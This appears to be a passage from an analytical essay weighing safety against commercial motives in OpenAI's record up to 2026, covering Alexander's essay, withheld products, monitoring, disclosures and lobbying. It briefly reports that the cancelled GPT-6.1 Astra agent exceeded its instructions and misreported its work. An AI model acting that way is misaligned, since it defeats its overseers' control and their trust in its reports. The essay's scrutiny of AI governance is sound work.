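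Alexander also set out what he thought OpenAI's defenders might say. Sooner or later an AI would do something frightening but survivable, such as killing a few people with a drone, and the shock would unite governments and researchers. It would be better for this to happen five years before superintelligence than five months before, so moving quickly now might be worth the lost time if it lengthened that interval. He was sceptical because the plan depended on too many people behaving well later. AI companies would have to become model citizens just as their products became most valuable, and governments would have to respond sensibly to the crisis.

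He then considered whether OpenAI was an ordinary company making soothing statements to ward off criticism. He quoted the writer Brian Chau's even more cynical suggestion that a company calling its own products dangerous is really boasting about how powerful they are. Alexander tried to resist such conclusions because he liked the people he knew at OpenAI and the company had talked about safety since its founding. But the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had also been likeable and talked about doing good, and Alexander had misjudged the company until its recent collapse exposed a fraud.

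Even so, the essay ends with some hope. OpenAI had volunteered commitments, including independent audits before releases and public standards for when to stop a training run. Alexander thought the public could enforce some of them and the courts perhaps others. He thought that if OpenAI kept its word, it might go from a laggard on safety to a model for other laboratories. He proposed thanking the company, helping it make the promises more precise and remaining on guard.

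The oil comparison fits best on who decides when the danger has begun. OpenAI gave itself that power in 2023 and still had most of it at the end of 2026. The comparison fits less well on what the company did once it saw danger, because it did stop some work. A fairer analogy for 2026 would be an oil company that shut down several wells after a spill, repaired them and then resumed drilling.

### What OpenAI gave up

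Some of OpenAI's most expensive decisions distinguish between the safety and commercial explanations better than others. OpenAI kept Voice Engine from the public while ElevenLabs and others sold similar tools, giving up income for the sake of people who were not its customers, which fits the safety explanation. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is less clear-cut, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a safety risk. The monitoring that OpenAI expanded in the summer of 2026 is better evidence of a safety motive, because it uses a lot of computing power and customers would hardly notice if the company stopped monitoring its own research.

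Most of these sacrifices came after the July attack. By then OpenAI faced investigators and worried investors, so even a company that cared mainly about profit would have had reasons to slow down. This timing makes the pauses weaker evidence of motive than the size of the sacrifices suggests. The pauses do meet part of Alexander's condition that companies should behave better as the stakes rise.

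OpenAI's disclosures are just as mixed. The company published an unflattering system card for GPT-6 Astra and reported incidents that outsiders might never have discovered. But the Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and has not done so. The group believes this may break California's AI safety law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). No court has ruled on the allegation.

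OpenAI's lobbying only partly supports Adler's suggestion that its leaders feel trapped. In 2023 Altman told Congress that the government should license the training of the most powerful models, but he later abandoned the idea. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made large developers write a safety plan and could have held them liable if they behaved unreasonably and caused a catastrophe. OpenAI suggested that such rules should be federal, but Adler doubted it would have supported a federal version. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California's governor for stronger rules, including independent audits. That request fits a company that wants its rivals bound by the same rules, but its opposition to SB 1047 does not.

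Mixed motives best explain this record. The people who developed the argument for iterative deployment appear to have believed it, and OpenAI sometimes acted on it to its own disadvantage. But when caution conflicted with the launch schedule before July 2026, OpenAI usually seems to have kept to the schedule.

### Records that would settle more

OpenAI holds several records that would separate the explanations better than further testimony about Altman's character:

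- The full forecasts for GPT-4 would count heavily for the business explanation if they predicted that a delay would prevent a lot of acceleration.
- The Deployment Safety Board's files would show how many launches it delayed and how often executives overruled it or went around it.
- Yearly figures for the computing power that safety researchers requested and received would settle the dispute over the 20% promise.
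- The complete emails about monitoring in 2026 might show whether the executives had safety reasons that the two employees left out.
- Revenue forecasts from before the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra would show how much OpenAI thought it was giving up. An estimate made afterwards would be less useful, because the company could then exaggerate its sacrifice.
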